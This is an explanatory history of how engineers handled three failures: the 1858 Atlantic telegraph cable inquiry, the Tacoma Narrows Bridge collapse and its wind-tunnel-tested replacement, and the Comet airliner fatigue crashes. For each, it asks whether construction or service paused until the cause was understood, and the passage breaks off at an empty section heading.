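The committee counted 11,364 miles of cable laid since 1851, of which little more than 3,000 were working. The Atlantic and Red Sea lines made up 5,699 of the roughly 8,300 miles that were not working. The high proportion of failed cable therefore mainly reflects a few very long lines, and several short ones between Britain and the Continent worked well.

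PBS's *The Committee of Inquiry* quotes the committee's conclusion that the failures had causes "which might have been guarded against". For the Atlantic cable, the committee listed a design made without experimental data, hasty and badly supervised manufacture, poor materials and careless handling. These findings were much harder on the company than the story about Whitehouse, which is evidence against the inquiry being a whitewash. Still, a finding that the failure was avoidable suited the company very well.

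The committee advised companies to write electrical requirements into their contracts, to use the best-conducting copper, and to test the cable throughout manufacture and laying. It also wanted depth soundings every two miles along the route, instead of every 10 to 15 miles as in existing surveys. Like the Royal Commission on iron, it could not compel anyone to follow its advice.

### A common unit, and how to find a fault

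Testing on this scale required a shared unit of resistance. English telegraph engineers used a mile of copper wire of a certain thickness, and the French used a kilometre of iron wire. Thomson had found that the resistance of two such copper wires could differ by almost a factor of two. The committee called for a standard, and in 1861 the British Association for the Advancement of Science set up a group to create one, whose work led to the ohm.

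As Not Even Past's *To Rule the Waves* explains, cable engineers needed precise measurements both to control quality in the factory and to locate faults on the seabed. Suppose a cable has a resistance of 10 units a mile, and the copper has come into direct contact with the sea somewhere. If a test from the shore gives 3,000 units, the fault is 300 miles out. (A partial leak has a resistance of its own, which makes the sum harder.)

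Whitehouse knew that signals arrived more weakly in Newfoundland than in Ireland, and reasoned correctly that the fault was nearer Ireland. Hunt gives the example of a leak ten miles from the Irish end with the same resistance as ten miles of cable. Half the current from Newfoundland would get past it to Ireland, but only about one part in 200 of the current from Ireland would reach Newfoundland. A fault 200 or 300 miles out could also badly weaken the signals at Newfoundland, and without a set of standard resistances to measure against, Whitehouse could only guess at the distance.

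### Whether anyone chose to wait

Cable laying continued without a moratorium. The contractors laid the second half of the Red Sea line after the committee had begun hearing evidence. Other cables went ahead in the Mediterranean, including one between Malta and Alexandria, and Bright says few of the cables laid in these years benefited from the inquiry. The great success of the period was a line to India through the Persian Gulf, which the government's engineers laid in sections in 1863 and 1864. They tested every joint and put the insulated wire under the pressure expected on the seabed.

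The closest thing to a pause for understanding was the government's decision to investigate before it took on further responsibility for cables. The decision limited the government's own spending but did not stop private companies from laying cables.

The pause in Atlantic cable-laying lasted far longer than the inquiry. In February 1861 a minister told the Commons that the report was with the printers, according to Hansard, and it came out that year. The company spent three more years looking for money. In 1862 Field addressed a large meeting of Boston merchants, who passed resolutions praising the project but subscribed no money.

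The American Civil War, which began in 1861, was probably not the main reason for their reluctance. Americans had bought only 27 of the 88 shares that Field reserved for them in 1856, well before the war. Bright thinks the war encouraged investors, partly because a cable might prevent misunderstandings between Britain and the United States. The money came together in 1864, during the war, and the contractors provided more than half of it by accepting shares as payment.

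A rival scheme also struggled to raise money. Its promoters proposed to cross the Atlantic by way of the Faroe Islands, Iceland and Greenland, so that no cable would be longer than about 700 miles. By the law of squares, the delay on the longest section would have been about an eighth of that on a 2,000-mile cable. A naval survey in 1860 found the route practicable despite the ice. The public still did not invest enough, partly because some people still feared the ice and partly because the 1858 cable had failed.

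The inquiry therefore probably delayed the next Atlantic cable very little, and may have brought it forward by reassuring investors. The years without a cable did mean lost opportunities to save money. On 31 August 1858, just before it failed, the first cable carried orders that stopped two regiments from sailing from Canada, which saved the government about £50,000. But the inquiry did not cause eight years of such losses, because the company could not have paid for a new cable anyway.

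### The cables of 1865 and 1866

The new cable had 300 pounds of copper per nautical mile, nearly three times as much as the old one. If the capacitance stayed the same, the extra copper alone would cut the delay by almost two-thirds. Hemp wrapped around each outer iron wire made the cable lighter in water, so it could support eleven miles of its own length. The *Great Eastern*, by far the largest ship afloat, could carry all of the deep-sea cable, so two ships no longer had to join their halves in mid-ocean.

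Much of this knowledge predated the inquiry. Thomson had published his law in 1855 and tested copper in 1857, and the chief engineer said he had recommended a thick core in 1856. The committee checked such claims, added experiments and put the results in one place with official backing. *Redeeming Failure* describes the committee's report as the bible of British cable practice.

The next attempt still failed. In July 1865 the electricians on the *Great Eastern* detected a fault after 84 miles. The crew hauled the cable back and found a piece of iron wire driven through the insulation. The same thing happened after 716 miles. While they were hauling in a third fault, about two-thirds of the way across, the machinery failed and the cable snapped in 2,000 fathoms of water (about 3,700 metres). The crew hooked the cable several times with grapnels, but their lifting gear kept breaking.

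The engineers returned the next summer with stronger lifting machinery and a way to monitor the insulation continuously, even while exchanging signals with the shore. They laid a new cable in fourteen days. Then they went back for the old one, and on 31 August 1866, after lowering the grapnel about thirty times, they caught it, spliced on a new length and completed a second line. At the time of the inquiry, experts had thought that a cable could not be recovered for repair from below about 400 fathoms.

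## Suspension bridges after the Tacoma Narrows collapse

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened on 1 July 1940 with the third-longest span in the world. On 7 November it twisted apart in a wind of about 42 miles an hour. Its replacement did not open for ten years, mostly because of war and a lack of money. During the delay, a professor in Seattle tested models of the new bridge in a wind tunnel, and the state changed the design because of his results.

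### A theory that saved steel

The deck of a suspension bridge hangs from cables strung between two towers. A lorry pulls the cables down where it stands and makes them rise elsewhere, so designers run a stiff girder or truss (an open framework of steel bars) along each side of the deck to spread the load. Older calculations assumed that the cables kept their shape under a load, which meant that the truss had to resist most of the bending.

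*Deflection theory* accounts for how the cables move. The bridge's own weight pulls them so tight that a small extra load hardly shifts them. The main span at Tacoma, for example, weighed about 8,000 tons, 400 times as much as a 20-ton lorry. The truss on a long, heavy bridge can therefore be much lighter than the older calculations required.

The engineer Leon Moisseiff introduced deflection theory to American suspension bridges with the Manhattan Bridge of 1909. According to *1940 Narrows Bridge*, a history by Washington State's transportation department, the theory could save hundreds of tons of steel on a single bridge. Designers who used it treated wind as a steady sideways push. The theory was sound for the loads it covered, and engineers still use it. But a bridge's truss also resists twisting and up-and-down waves, and the calculations did not show whether a designer had removed too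 much of it.

At Tacoma, the state's engineer, Clark Eldridge, had designed a bridge with trusses 25 feet deep, estimated to cost $11 million. The federal Public Works Administration agreed to pay 45 percent of the construction cost but required the state to hire a more prominent consultant. The state hired Moisseiff, who had said he could cut the cost to $7 million. He replaced the trusses with plate girders, solid walls of steel only 8 feet deep.

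| Bridge | Main span (ft) | Width between cables or trusses (ft) | Depth of girder or truss (ft) | Span ÷ width | Span ÷ depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate, 1937 | 4,200 | 90 | 25 | 47 | 168 |
| Bronx-Whitestone, 1939 | 2,300 | 74 | 11 | 31 | 209 |
| Eldridge's design, 1938 | 2,600 | 39 | 25 | 67 | 104 |
| Tacoma Narrows, 1940 | 2,800 | 39 | 8 | 72 | 350 |

Eldridge's bridge would have been much deeper than Moisseiff's but almost as narrow for its length, because traffic forecasts justified only two lanes. Engineers who have since studied Eldridge's design believe it would have survived the wind that destroyed Moisseiff's.

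WSDOT's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history* records that the state's engineers called Moisseiff's plan "fundamentally unsound". T. L. Condron, who reviewed the plan for the state's Toll Bridge Authority in September 1938, found no precedent for such a narrow bridge and recommended widening it. But he hesitated to criticise a man of Moisseiff's reputation, and accepted his figures for how far the deck would move. The authority built the bridge at the original width.

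### How engineers forgot about the wind

Nineteenth-century engineers knew that wind could wreck a flexible deck. In 1839, a storm blew away the roadway of Thomas Telford's suspension bridge over the Menai Strait. WSDOT counts ten suspension bridges that wind destroyed or badly damaged between 1818 and 1889. John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, studied such failures closely. According to the engineering history *Suspension Bridges*, he concentrated on how his own bridges might fail and gave them stiff decks and extra stays.

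His success probably helped engineers forget the danger. Heavy, stiff bridges hardly moved in the wind, so the next generation had little reason to think about wind. By the 1930s leading designers blamed the old failures on heavy traffic and poor workmanship. WSDOT's *Lessons from the failure of a great machine* quotes the historian David Billington, who found that they had shown almost no awareness that wind could move a deck up and down. Four months after the collapse, J. K. Finch, a professor at Columbia University, published a history of the earlier failures. He wrote that the motions at Tacoma were not new and that engineers had forgotten them.

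More recent warnings came from the Thousand Islands, Deer Isle and Bronx-Whitestone bridges. All three were finished in 1938 or 1939 with shallow plate girders, and had moved in the wind enough to need extra support.

### The collapse

The Tacoma deck began to heave while workmen were still building it. Drivers on the finished bridge sometimes saw the car ahead sink out of sight behind a wave in the road, and they named it Galloping Gertie. David Glenn, the Public Works Administration's engineer on the site, refused to recommend accepting the bridge, but his agency accepted it anyway. The Toll Bridge Authority hired F. B. Farquharson, an engineering professor at the University of Washington, to find a way to steady it. Tie-down cables snapped soon after workmen fitted them. Diagonal ties between the deck and the main cables at mid-span lasted until November.

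STRUCTURE's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940* describes the bridge's last morning. The wind rose from 38 miles an hour early on to 42 by ten o'clock. At first the deck rose and fell about three feet, 38 times a minute. Shortly after ten, the band that fastened the ties to the north cable slipped, and the motion changed abruptly to a twist. The two halves of the span tilted in opposite directions, up to 45 degrees each way, 12 times a minute.

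Farquharson walked out along the centre line, which hardly moved, to rescue a dog from an abandoned car, but the dog bit him and would not leave. At 11:02 a 600-foot length of roadway fell into the water, and about six minutes later almost all the rest of the main span fell too. The dog was the only casualty. Olson, Wolf and Hook (2015), in *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse*, found that the well-known video copies show the twisting 50 percent too fast, because technicians had misjudged the speed of the original film.

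### Why a steady wind can build up a twist

Textbooks usually explained the collapse as *resonance*, in which repeated pushes build up a large motion because they match an object's natural rhythm, as when someone pushes a child on a swing. Gusts in time with the bridge could have done this, but the wind at Tacoma was fairly steady. Some writers proposed that the rhythm came from vortices, the whirls that air sheds at a regular rate as it passes a solid object. Green and Unruh point out in *Tacoma Bridge Failure* that in a 42-mile-an-hour wind the deck would have shed vortices about once a second, while it twisted only once every five seconds.

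The better explanation is *self-excited oscillation*, in which the motion itself makes the wind push at the right moments. A violin string behaves this way under a steadily moving bow. In bridges and aircraft, engineers call it *flutter*. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge* gives a simplified equation for the twist of a piece of deck:

θ″ + (*b* − *a*)θ′ + ω²θ = 0

Here θ is the angle of the deck, θ′ is how fast that angle is changing, and θ″ is how fast θ′ is changing. The term ω²θ is the springiness that pulls the deck back to level, and ω sets how fast the deck naturally oscillates. *b* is the bridge's own *damping*, the friction that makes motion die away. The wind adds a twisting force *a*θ′, proportional to the speed of the twist, and moving it to the left-hand side makes the coefficient of θ′ *b* − *a*.

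In a light wind *a* is negative, so the wind adds to the damping and steadies the deck. As the wind rises, *a* becomes positive and eventually exceeds *b*. The total damping is then negative, and each swing is larger than the last. The swings grow as e^((*a* − *b*)*t*/2), where *t* is time. If (*a* − *b*)/2 were 0.01 per second, for example, the swings would double in size about every 70 seconds, or every 14 twists at Tacoma's rate. Other effects slow the growth, but they did not prevent the collapse at Tacoma.

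The two explanations for the collapse, resonance and flutter, call for different remedies. To prevent resonance, designers try to keep the bridge's natural frequency away from the frequency of the wind's pushes. Flutter generally gets worse as the wind strengthens, so designers have to raise the wind speed at which it begins above any the bridge is likely to meet.

Engineers still disagree about how the air supplied the energy. In a model by Allan Larsen, which Green and Unruh describe, a vortex forms at the windward edge each time the deck passes level, then drifts across, and the low pressure inside it pulls on the deck. If the vortex crosses in less time than one full twist takes, it adds more energy than it removes. For a 39-foot deck twisting every five seconds, Larsen's figures give a threshold wind speed of roughly 20 miles an hour, half the speed that morning. That would fit the idea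 that the ties had been holding the twist back until the band slipped. MIT OpenCourseWare gives a threshold of about 40, but bases it only on the approximate wind speed when the bridge failed. Green and Unruh find that Larsen's model does not match the measured damping in stronger winds.

### The official board and the textbooks

The federal government appointed the engineers Othmar Ammann, Theodore von Kármán and Glenn Woodruff to investigate. Their report, *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (1941), appeared less than five months after the collapse. They found that the bridge could safely resist all the steady forces designers usually considered, and that the materials and workmanship were good. It failed because it was extraordinarily flexible and had little capacity to absorb motion. Nobody had realised that forces known to wreck small, light bridges could affect one this size.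 The engineers also concluded that the usual tests of rigidity under steady loads do not necessarily apply to moving loads.

The board thought turbulence had probably caused the vertical waves, but it recognised that twisting, once started, tended to grow in high winds. Its report included wind-tunnel tests on a model of a short section of the deck, in which the damping changed from positive to negative as the wind speed increased.

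The board wanted more research but did not recommend waiting for it. STRUCTURE reprints the board's conclusion that engineers already knew enough to design a safe suspension bridge "of any practicable span". The board added that further research should make such bridges more economical. Ammann had a stake in this conclusion because he had designed the Bronx-Whitestone Bridge, with Moisseiff as his consultant. Still, the claim was reasonable if it meant that engineers could go back to deep trusses, as they soon did.

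Few people seem to have read the 1941 report. The New York Times blamed resonance two days after the collapse, and a popular classroom film and a leading physics textbook repeated the explanation in the 1960s. *Resonance, Tacoma Narrows bridge failure, and undergraduate physics textbooks* (Billah and Scanlan, 1991) corrected it, explaining that the bridge's twisting had drawn energy from the wind, an effect that grows with wind speed instead of peaking at one speed. In *Observations on Low-Speed Aeroelasticity*, Scanlan (2002) still considered the 1941 report the most accurate early account.

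### Farquharson's wind tunnel

In July 1941 the state appointed Dexter Smith to design a replacement. By October he had a plan for a four-lane bridge with deep, open trusses, much like Eldridge's. The design returned to an older practice, and Smith drew it up before the laboratory for testing it existed.

Farquharson's laboratory, a 100-foot building with its own wind tunnel, was built in 1942. He used two kinds of model. A *section model* is a short, rigid length of deck mounted on springs, so many shapes can be tried cheaply. A full model reproduces the whole bridge, including the way its parts bend. Farquharson's full models were at 1:50 scale, with a 56-foot main span. Dated photographs in the University of Washington Libraries' *University of Washington Engineering Experiment Station collection of Tacoma Narrows Bridge photographs* show him testing models of the old bridge from 1942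 and of the new one from 1943.

Tests on the model of the old bridge confirmed that excessive flexibility had made it vulnerable to the wind. Smith's design was far steadier. WSDOT's *Aftermath* reports that the twisting almost disappeared when Farquharson added open steel gratings to the roadway to let air through. He and Smith then added a second layer of horizontal bracing and hydraulic shock absorbers. The tests ran until 1947 and cost just over $88,000, well under one percent of the new bridge's cost.

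The engineers required the deck to remain stable in winds of up to 118 miles an hour, even when the wind struck at up to 15 degrees from the horizontal. Irwin, Stoyanoff and colleagues (2005), in *Tacoma Narrows 50 years later*, report that it took 76 different deck sections to find one that passed, which had three rows of vents in the road.

The requirement was probably much stricter than it needed to be. Engineers had hung smoke bombs from the old bridge's remaining cables and seen the smoke blow almost level, but they disregarded this result in case the surrounding hills deflected winds from other directions. Twenty months of measurements over the Severn Estuary in Britain later suggested a very strong wind would slope by only about one degree across a whole bridge. When Washington State planned a second bridge alongside, Irwin and colleagues tested the 1950 deck again and saw no flutter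 in winds of up to about 140 miles an hour. To find out whether the state could safely cover the vents, they hung a 1.3-tonne weight from a forklift and swung it across the closed road at night to measure how the bridge twisted. They concluded it would be stable without the vents.

The 1950 bridge had trusses 33 feet deep and cables 60 feet apart, and WSDOT calls it 58 times as rigid as the old one. Its span was 85 times the depth of its trusses, while the old bridge's span was 350 times the depth of Moisseiff's girders.

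### Bridges already standing

Engineers also had to deal with bridges designed on the same assumptions. In 1946 Ammann added 14-foot trusses to the Bronx-Whitestone Bridge, giving up the slim profile that had made it famous.

The Golden Gate Bridge had trusses 25 feet deep, but only a single layer of horizontal bracing, so its deck could still twist fairly easily. On 1 December 1951 gusts reached 69 miles an hour and officials closed the bridge for about four hours. An engineer, Mr. Mohn, told the Associated Press (2012) that the deck twisted until the lamp posts at mid-span struck the main cables, and that the storm almost destroyed the bridge. However, the Golden Gate Bridge District's *Bridge Closures Over the Years* says inspectors at the time found the structure sound but recommended more bracing.

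Workmen fitted the lower bracing across the bottom of the trusses in 1953 and 1954. Together with the trusses and the existing upper bracing, it formed a closed frame, which is much harder to twist than an open one. The district says this raised the bridge's stability in wind by 35 percent. Scanlan still judged the bridge only marginally stable in 2002. In the early 1990s he had helped test models that showed streamlined edges would improve its stability considerably.

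The Golden Gate Bridge stayed in use for the eleven years between the Tacoma Narrows collapse and the storm that damaged it. American Scientist's *Altering an Icon* says there was already concern about the bridge after 1940, because winds in the strait can gust to 75 miles an hour. The repair came only after the storm damage.

### The theory arrives, and decks become thin again

In 1948 Friedrich Bleich of Columbia University tried to calculate bridge flutter with a theory developed for aircraft wings. Scanlan thought this was clearly a mistake. Air flows smoothly around a thin wing but breaks away from the square edges of a bridge deck, and no wing formula describes the resulting flow.

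In the late 1960s and early 1970s, Scanlan and his students worked around the problem by setting a section model moving in the wind tunnel and measuring how the forces on it depended on its position and speed. These measurements gave numbers called *flutter derivatives*. One of them describes how the wind affects the damping of a twisting motion, and corresponds to *a* in the equation above. An engineer measures the derivatives over a range of wind speeds, then combines them with the calculated motions of the whole bridge to find the wind speed at which flutter begins.

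The method still depends on experiment, because engineers measure the wind forces on scale models rather than deriving them from first principles. It works well, however. Two research groups used it to predict the response of a large model of Japan's Akashi Kaikyo Bridge, then the longest suspension bridge in the world, to within 10 percent. Scanlan's main remaining worry was that air may not flow around a small model exactly as it does around a full-size bridge.

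British engineers had meanwhile found an alternative to the deep truss. Scruton (1952), in *An Experimental Investigation of the Aerodynamic Stability of Suspension Bridges*, published wind-tunnel tests for a proposed bridge over the Severn. William Brown, one of the bridge's designers, learnt from the engineers at Tacoma, according to *Tacoma Narrows Bridge*, an account of the 1950 bridge. The Severn Bridge opened in 1966 with a flat, hollow steel box as its deck. The box's tapered edges disturb the air less, and its closed shape resists twisting.

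The Severn deck was only 10 feet deep, and its span of 3,240 feet was 324 times that depth, not far from the ratio at Tacoma in 1940. Shallow depth had been only part of the problem. The 1941 board had doubted that streamlining would help, and had seen some evidence that it might make twisting worse. The Severn's designers relied on their own tests, and they changed the deck's structure as well as its shape.

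### Whether there was a pause

American engineers opened five suspension bridges with main spans of 2,300 feet or more between 1931 and 1940. They did not begin another on that scale until April 1948, when work started on the Tacoma replacement. Work on two somewhat shorter bridges, the Delaware Memorial Bridge (2,150 feet) and the Chesapeake Bay Bridge (1,600 feet), began in 1949. Judging by completed spans, the 1940s look like a moratorium on large suspension bridges.

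Nobody had ordered or agreed to a pause in building suspension bridges. In 1942 the federal Commissioner of Public Roads set up an advisory board on suspension bridges at the request of engineers, and it met until 1954. Its main report is dated 1952, after the new bridges at Tacoma and over the Delaware had opened. During the war, American engineers also built a suspension bridge with a 930-foot span over the Peace River in Canada, because the army needed the Alaska Highway. Engineers were evidently still willing to build suspension bridges when they were given the steel.

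The war explains most of the delay at Tacoma. The day after the collapse, a local newspaper forecast a new span by July. The state argued with its insurers until August 1941, when they settled for $4 million. Smith's design was ready in October, but the attack on Pearl Harbor came in December. Steel went to the war effort, including steel the state had salvaged from the old bridge. After 1945 steel was still scarce, insurance was hard to arrange, and bigger cities were competing for the same investors. WSDOT's *Aftermath* recounts that the state completed the financing only in March 1948, after Farquharson had finished his tests.

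The longer gap may have included a shorter pause for understanding. The state wanted a model of the new bridge to pass wind tunnel tests before it built the real one, which is an exit condition for such a pause. Farquharson was testing the new design by 1943, so in peacetime this requirement might have delayed construction by a year or two. It probably added nothing to the delay caused by the war.

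Builders resumed work with stiffer decks and model tests well before the theory was complete. Scanlan's flutter derivatives came about twenty years after the new Tacoma bridge opened. David Steinman's Mackinac Bridge in Michigan, which opened in 1957, had a main span of 3,800 feet and deep trusses. The University of Washington had tested that design too. Federal rules later required wind-tunnel analysis for any bridge built with federal money. Scanlan knew of no comparable collapse from wind since 1940, although many bridges had continued to move in the wind.

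Caution required more steel. The new Tacoma bridge cost $14 million and the old one $6.4 million, but the new one had twice as many lanes and the state paid post-war prices, so the difference is a poor measure of what the added stiffness cost. A better measure is the $4 million that Moisseiff had offered to save by changing Eldridge's design. The delay also inconvenienced travellers. Ferries carried about 2,100 vehicles a day across the Narrows in 1950, while the new bridge carried about 3,600 a day in its first eleven weeks.

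## The Comet airliner and metal fatigue

The de Havilland Comet, the world's first jet airliner, entered service on 2 May 1952. One broke up in the air near the Italian island of Elba on 10 January 1954, and its airline grounded the others. Engineers could not find the cause, so they modified every part they suspected, and the Comets returned to service on 23 March. On 8 April, another broke up near Naples. The British government withdrew the Comet's airworthiness certificate on 12 April, and airlines did not carry passengers in Comets again until October 1958. Investigators traced the Elba crash to metal fatigue in the pressure cabin, the sealed part of the fuselage where the passengers and crew sat, rather than to engine failure.

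### Thin skin and high pressure

Jet engines are more efficient at high altitude, so de Havilland designed the Comet to cruise above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners. People can't breathe properly at that height, so the aircraft had to keep its cabin at the pressure found at about 8,000 feet. At 40,000 feet, the pressure inside the cabin was 8.25 pounds per square inch higher than the pressure outside, a difference about 50% greater than in other airliners. The engines were also weak by later standards, so de Havilland made the structure as light as it could. Most of the cabin's aluminium skin was 0.028 inches (0.7 millimetres) thick, increasing to 0.036 inches around the windows.

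The cabin was a tube 10 feet 3 inches across. Suppose someone cuts a one-inch length of it into an upper and a lower half. The pressure *p* pushes the halves apart with a force of *p* × 2*r*, where *r* is the tube's radius. Two strips of skin, each of thickness *t*, hold the halves together, so the stress in the skin is

σ = (*p* × 2*r*) ÷ 2*t* = *pr* ÷ *t*

Engineers call this the *hoop stress* because it runs round the tube like the tension in a barrel hoop. For the Comet, it was 8.25 × 61.5 ÷ 0.028, or about 18,100 pounds per square inch. The alloy broke at about 65,000, so the cabin appeared to have a comfortable safety factor of more than three.

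But a cabin needs windows, doors and hatches. The skin cannot carry tension across these openings, so the tension passes around them and concentrates at the corners. Investigators later measured how much the skin stretched near one opening and estimated a stress of about 43,000 pounds per square inch at its edge, three times the hoop stress in the thicker skin.

To find out how long a metal lasts, engineers load samples repeatedly, each at a different stress, and plot the stress against the number of loads each sample survived. Samples under higher stress survive fewer loads. For steel, the curve levels off at a stress the metal can bear indefinitely, but aluminium alloys generally have no such safe level.

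Withey (2019), in *The Real Story of the Comet Disasters*, used the old test records to calculate that cracks in the Comet's alloy grew at a rate proportional to the fifth power of the stress, so doubling the stress would make a crack grow 32 times as fast. De Havilland had estimated a stress of 28,000 pounds per square inch near the window corners, but this was an average over two or three inches of skin, and cracks start where the stress is highest. The stress there was 43,000 pounds per square inch, about 1.54 times the average, which would make a crack grow about 8.5 times as fast. A prediction of the cabin's life based on the average stress would therefore have been more than eight times too long.

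De Havilland trusted tests more than calculations, so it did not rely on such predictions. British rules required a cabin to withstand one and a third times its working pressure without permanent stretching, and twice its working pressure without breaking. De Havilland designed the Comet's cabin for two and a half times the working pressure and tested sections of it at twice the working pressure. The company and the Air Registration Board, which set the technical requirements for British aircraft, believed that a cabin that survived such a test would not fail from fatigue in normal use. But the margin only protected the cabin against a single large load, and fatigue in normal use results from thousands of ordinary loads.

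Engineers had known about fatigue since the railway accidents of the 1840s, but in aircraft they worried mostly about wings. Gusts bend a wing many times on every flight, while the cabin is pressurised only once. Official committees began to ask about cabin fatigue only in 1952. In July 1953 de Havilland began repeatedly pressurising a front section of cabin that had already been through about 2,000 loadings in earlier tests. It went through another 16,000, making about 18,000 in all, before a crack at a window corner ended the test in September. De Havilland wanted the cabin to last for 10,000 flights, and no Comet had yet made more than about 800.

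### The first stop

A Comet had already broken up near Calcutta in May 1953, killing 43 people. It was flying through a violent storm, and an Indian court blamed either the gusts or the pilot's handling of the controls.

The aircraft had left Rome for London and was climbing through about 27,000 feet near Elba, in good weather, when a radio message from its captain stopped mid-sentence. All 35 people on board died. The airline, the British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC), suspended its Comet passenger services at once. This first stop was the airline's own decision, as the minister responsible for aviation left the Comet's certificate in force.

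A committee of engineers from BOAC, de Havilland and the Air Registration Board listed everything that might have gone wrong, including fire, gusts, faulty controls, a burst window and fatigue in the wing. They thought fire was the most likely cause. They had steel plates fitted around the engines to catch broken turbine blades, although no blade in that type of engine had ever broken. They took wing fatigue seriously because cracks had just appeared in a prototype's wing during a test. But de Havilland's designers still thought the 18,000 loadings had removed any doubt about the cabin.

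The minister's advisers were frank about how little anyone knew. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) quotes Lord Brabazon, the Air Registration Board's chairman, who wrote that the modifications covered "every possibility that imagination has suggested". On 5 March the Air Safety Board, a separate group of advisers, told the minister that nobody had found a satisfactory cause. It could not rule out a cause common to the Elba and Calcutta crashes. Both boards still recommended that flights resume once engineers had made the modifications and flight-tested them.

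The first grounding could therefore end once engineers had finished a list of modifications, even if they had not learned why the aircraft had broken up. The engines from the wreck reached de Havilland's works only on 21 March, two days before passengers flew again, and the front of the cabin was still on the seabed.

The court of inquiry later decided that nobody was to blame for the return to service. Airlines did not normally ground a whole type after one unexplained accident, and the experts had dealt with every danger they could think of. That was fair to the people involved, but it also shows how much the decision to resume flights depended on the de Havilland test.

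### The tank at Farnborough

The Naples aircraft, too, had left Rome and was near the top of its climb. A South African crew was flying it, and all 21 people on board died. BOAC stopped its Comet services again, and this time the government withdrew the certificate, so the airline could not resume services without official approval. The wreckage lay about 950 metres down, too deep to recover.

The government asked Arnold Hall, the director of the Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough, to investigate both crashes. His staff were struck by how similar the crashes were, and the earlier modifications seemed to rule out many possible causes. On 18 April he decided to test a whole cabin by pressurising it repeatedly.

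Workers built a steel tank 112 feet long around a Comet from BOAC's fleet, with the wings sticking out through rubber seals. They filled both the cabin and the tank with water, so that the water outside supported the weight of the water inside, then pumped more water into the cabin to raise its pressure. Compressed air stores so much energy that a cabin filled with it would have burst with the force of a 500-pound bomb if it had failed, destroying the evidence of where the break began. Water hardly compresses, so a break releases little energy and engineers can repair the cabin and test it again.

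Jacks bent the wings to imitate gusts while the pressure rose and fell. According to Time's *The Fate of Yoke Peter*, the team could reproduce the effects of a three-hour flight in five minutes. About every thousand simulated flights, they raised the pressure to one and a third times the normal level.

The aircraft had already made 1,230 pressurised flights. Its cabin split at the corner of an escape hatch after about 1,830 more simulated flights in the tank, or roughly 3,060 in total. The cabin failed during one of the higher-pressure checks, but the court thought the crack would have spread in much the same way after a few more normal loadings. Algae from the water had discoloured part of the broken surface, which showed that the crack had been open for several loadings before the final break.

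Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* dates the failure to no later than 24 June, less than ten weeks after Hall's decision. The first stop had lasted slightly longer, so if the same team had begun the same test on 11 January and worked at the same speed, it would have had its result a few days before the Comets returned to service. BOAC's committee lacked some of Hall's resources and the urgency created by a second crash, but mainly it lacked a reason to doubt the cabin.

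### Finding the first crack

The tank test showed that a Comet cabin could fail from fatigue. The investigators needed the wreckage to establish whether the Comet lost off Elba had failed that way, and it lay 70 to 100 fathoms down. The Royal Navy searched for it with underwater television cameras, which nobody had used for such a purpose before. By the end of August the Navy had recovered about 70 percent of the aircraft by weight.

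Pieces of the cabin had left paint and scratches on the wings in a pattern possible only if the wings were still whole when the pieces hit them, so the cabin had burst first. Investigators also released wooden models of the Comet from a balloon. The models were built to break where investigators suspected the real aircraft had, and the pieces fell in a pattern that matched the wreckage.

They reasoned that the burst must have thrown some pieces clear, and extended the search back along the flight path towards Rome. In August an Italian fishing boat brought up a section of the cabin roof. It contained two small windows that covered radio aerials, and the roof had split lengthwise through their corners. Experts found signs of fatigue at the edge of a bolt hole near one corner of the rear window. The court thought the break had probably begun there but could not be certain.

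The engines had been running normally until the cabin burst and the wing pitched suddenly nose-down, and that motion damaged them. One engine lost its turbine disc, and the other three had nearly identical damage, with cracks in the same places. De Havilland's engineers hung a running engine in a frame and let it swing like a pendulum. When it turned at nearly 180 degrees a second, the part that held the disc broke in the same way.

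Not everyone accepted fatigue as the explanation. Bruno Jablonsky, a propeller specialist, blamed the glue that joined the skin to its stiffeners. He suggested that the skin and stiffeners could differ in temperature by up to 70°C and pull the joint apart, but flight tests found a difference of only about 10°C. Walter Tye, the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, made the better objection that if 3,000 flights was a typical life, it seemed unlikely that one aircraft would fail after 1,290 flights and another after 900.

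Percy Walker, who led the structures department at Farnborough, replied that supposedly identical structures under high stress can differ in life by a factor of at least nine, while the three Comets differed by a factor of just over three. Nobody could tell from one test whether the tank aircraft was a strong specimen or a weak one, and the tank test did not reproduce some of the vibration of real flight. Tye admitted that he could not name another cause. The court accepted fatigue as the cause of the Elba crash, but said only that it was a possible cause of the Naples crash.

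Later work supports Walker. Withey examined a replica of the broken surface from Elba under an electron microscope and found a flaw about 1.5 millimetres long beside the bolt hole, probably left by manufacturing. He calculated that a crack starting from that flaw would destroy the cabin after 1,272 flights, and the aircraft had made 1,290. The method is not precise enough to expect such a close match, because a stress only 10 percent lower would have given about 2,150 flights. Still, the calculation shows that one small flaw could account for the aircraft's short life.

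### Why the earlier test misled de Havilland

De Havilland's test section had survived 18,000 loadings, but a complete aircraft survived only about 3,060. Hall suggested that the company had accidentally strengthened the section before the fatigue test.

In the earlier tests, engineers had loaded the section to 16.5 pounds per square inch, twice the working pressure. On a simple calculation, that would raise the stress at a window corner to 86,000 pounds per square inch, about 30 percent more than the alloy could bear. But aluminium can stretch a little before it breaks, and a small area at the corner stretched permanently. When the engineers released the pressure, the surrounding skin shrank back to its original size and squeezed the stretched area. Each normal loading then had to overcome this squeeze before it could put the corner under tension, so the peak tension there was much lower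 than in an ordinary Comet.

The aircraft in service had not had this treatment. The one in the Farnborough tank had never been pressurised to more than one and a third times its working pressure.

*De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, an account by the US Federal Aviation Administration, calls the reuse of the section the "significant misstep". Robert Harper, de Havilland's chief structural engineer, told the court he had known that heavy loading might lengthen the section's life, but thought that 18,000 loadings left an ample margin. The court found that his view had been reasonable at the time. It also thought the heavy loading only partly explained how long the section lasted. The section was an incomplete cabin, closed off by a stiff wall close enough to the windows to change the stresses around them.

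The test was also milder than the one regulators were proposing. In June 1953 the Air Registration Board had suggested 15,000 loadings at 1.25 times the working pressure, partly to allow for cabins weaker than average. De Havilland used roughly the working pressure. If damage grows with the fifth power of stress, the board's test would have been about as severe as 46,000 loadings at working pressure. The section had survived far fewer, even with the help of its earlier treatment.

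### The story of the square windows

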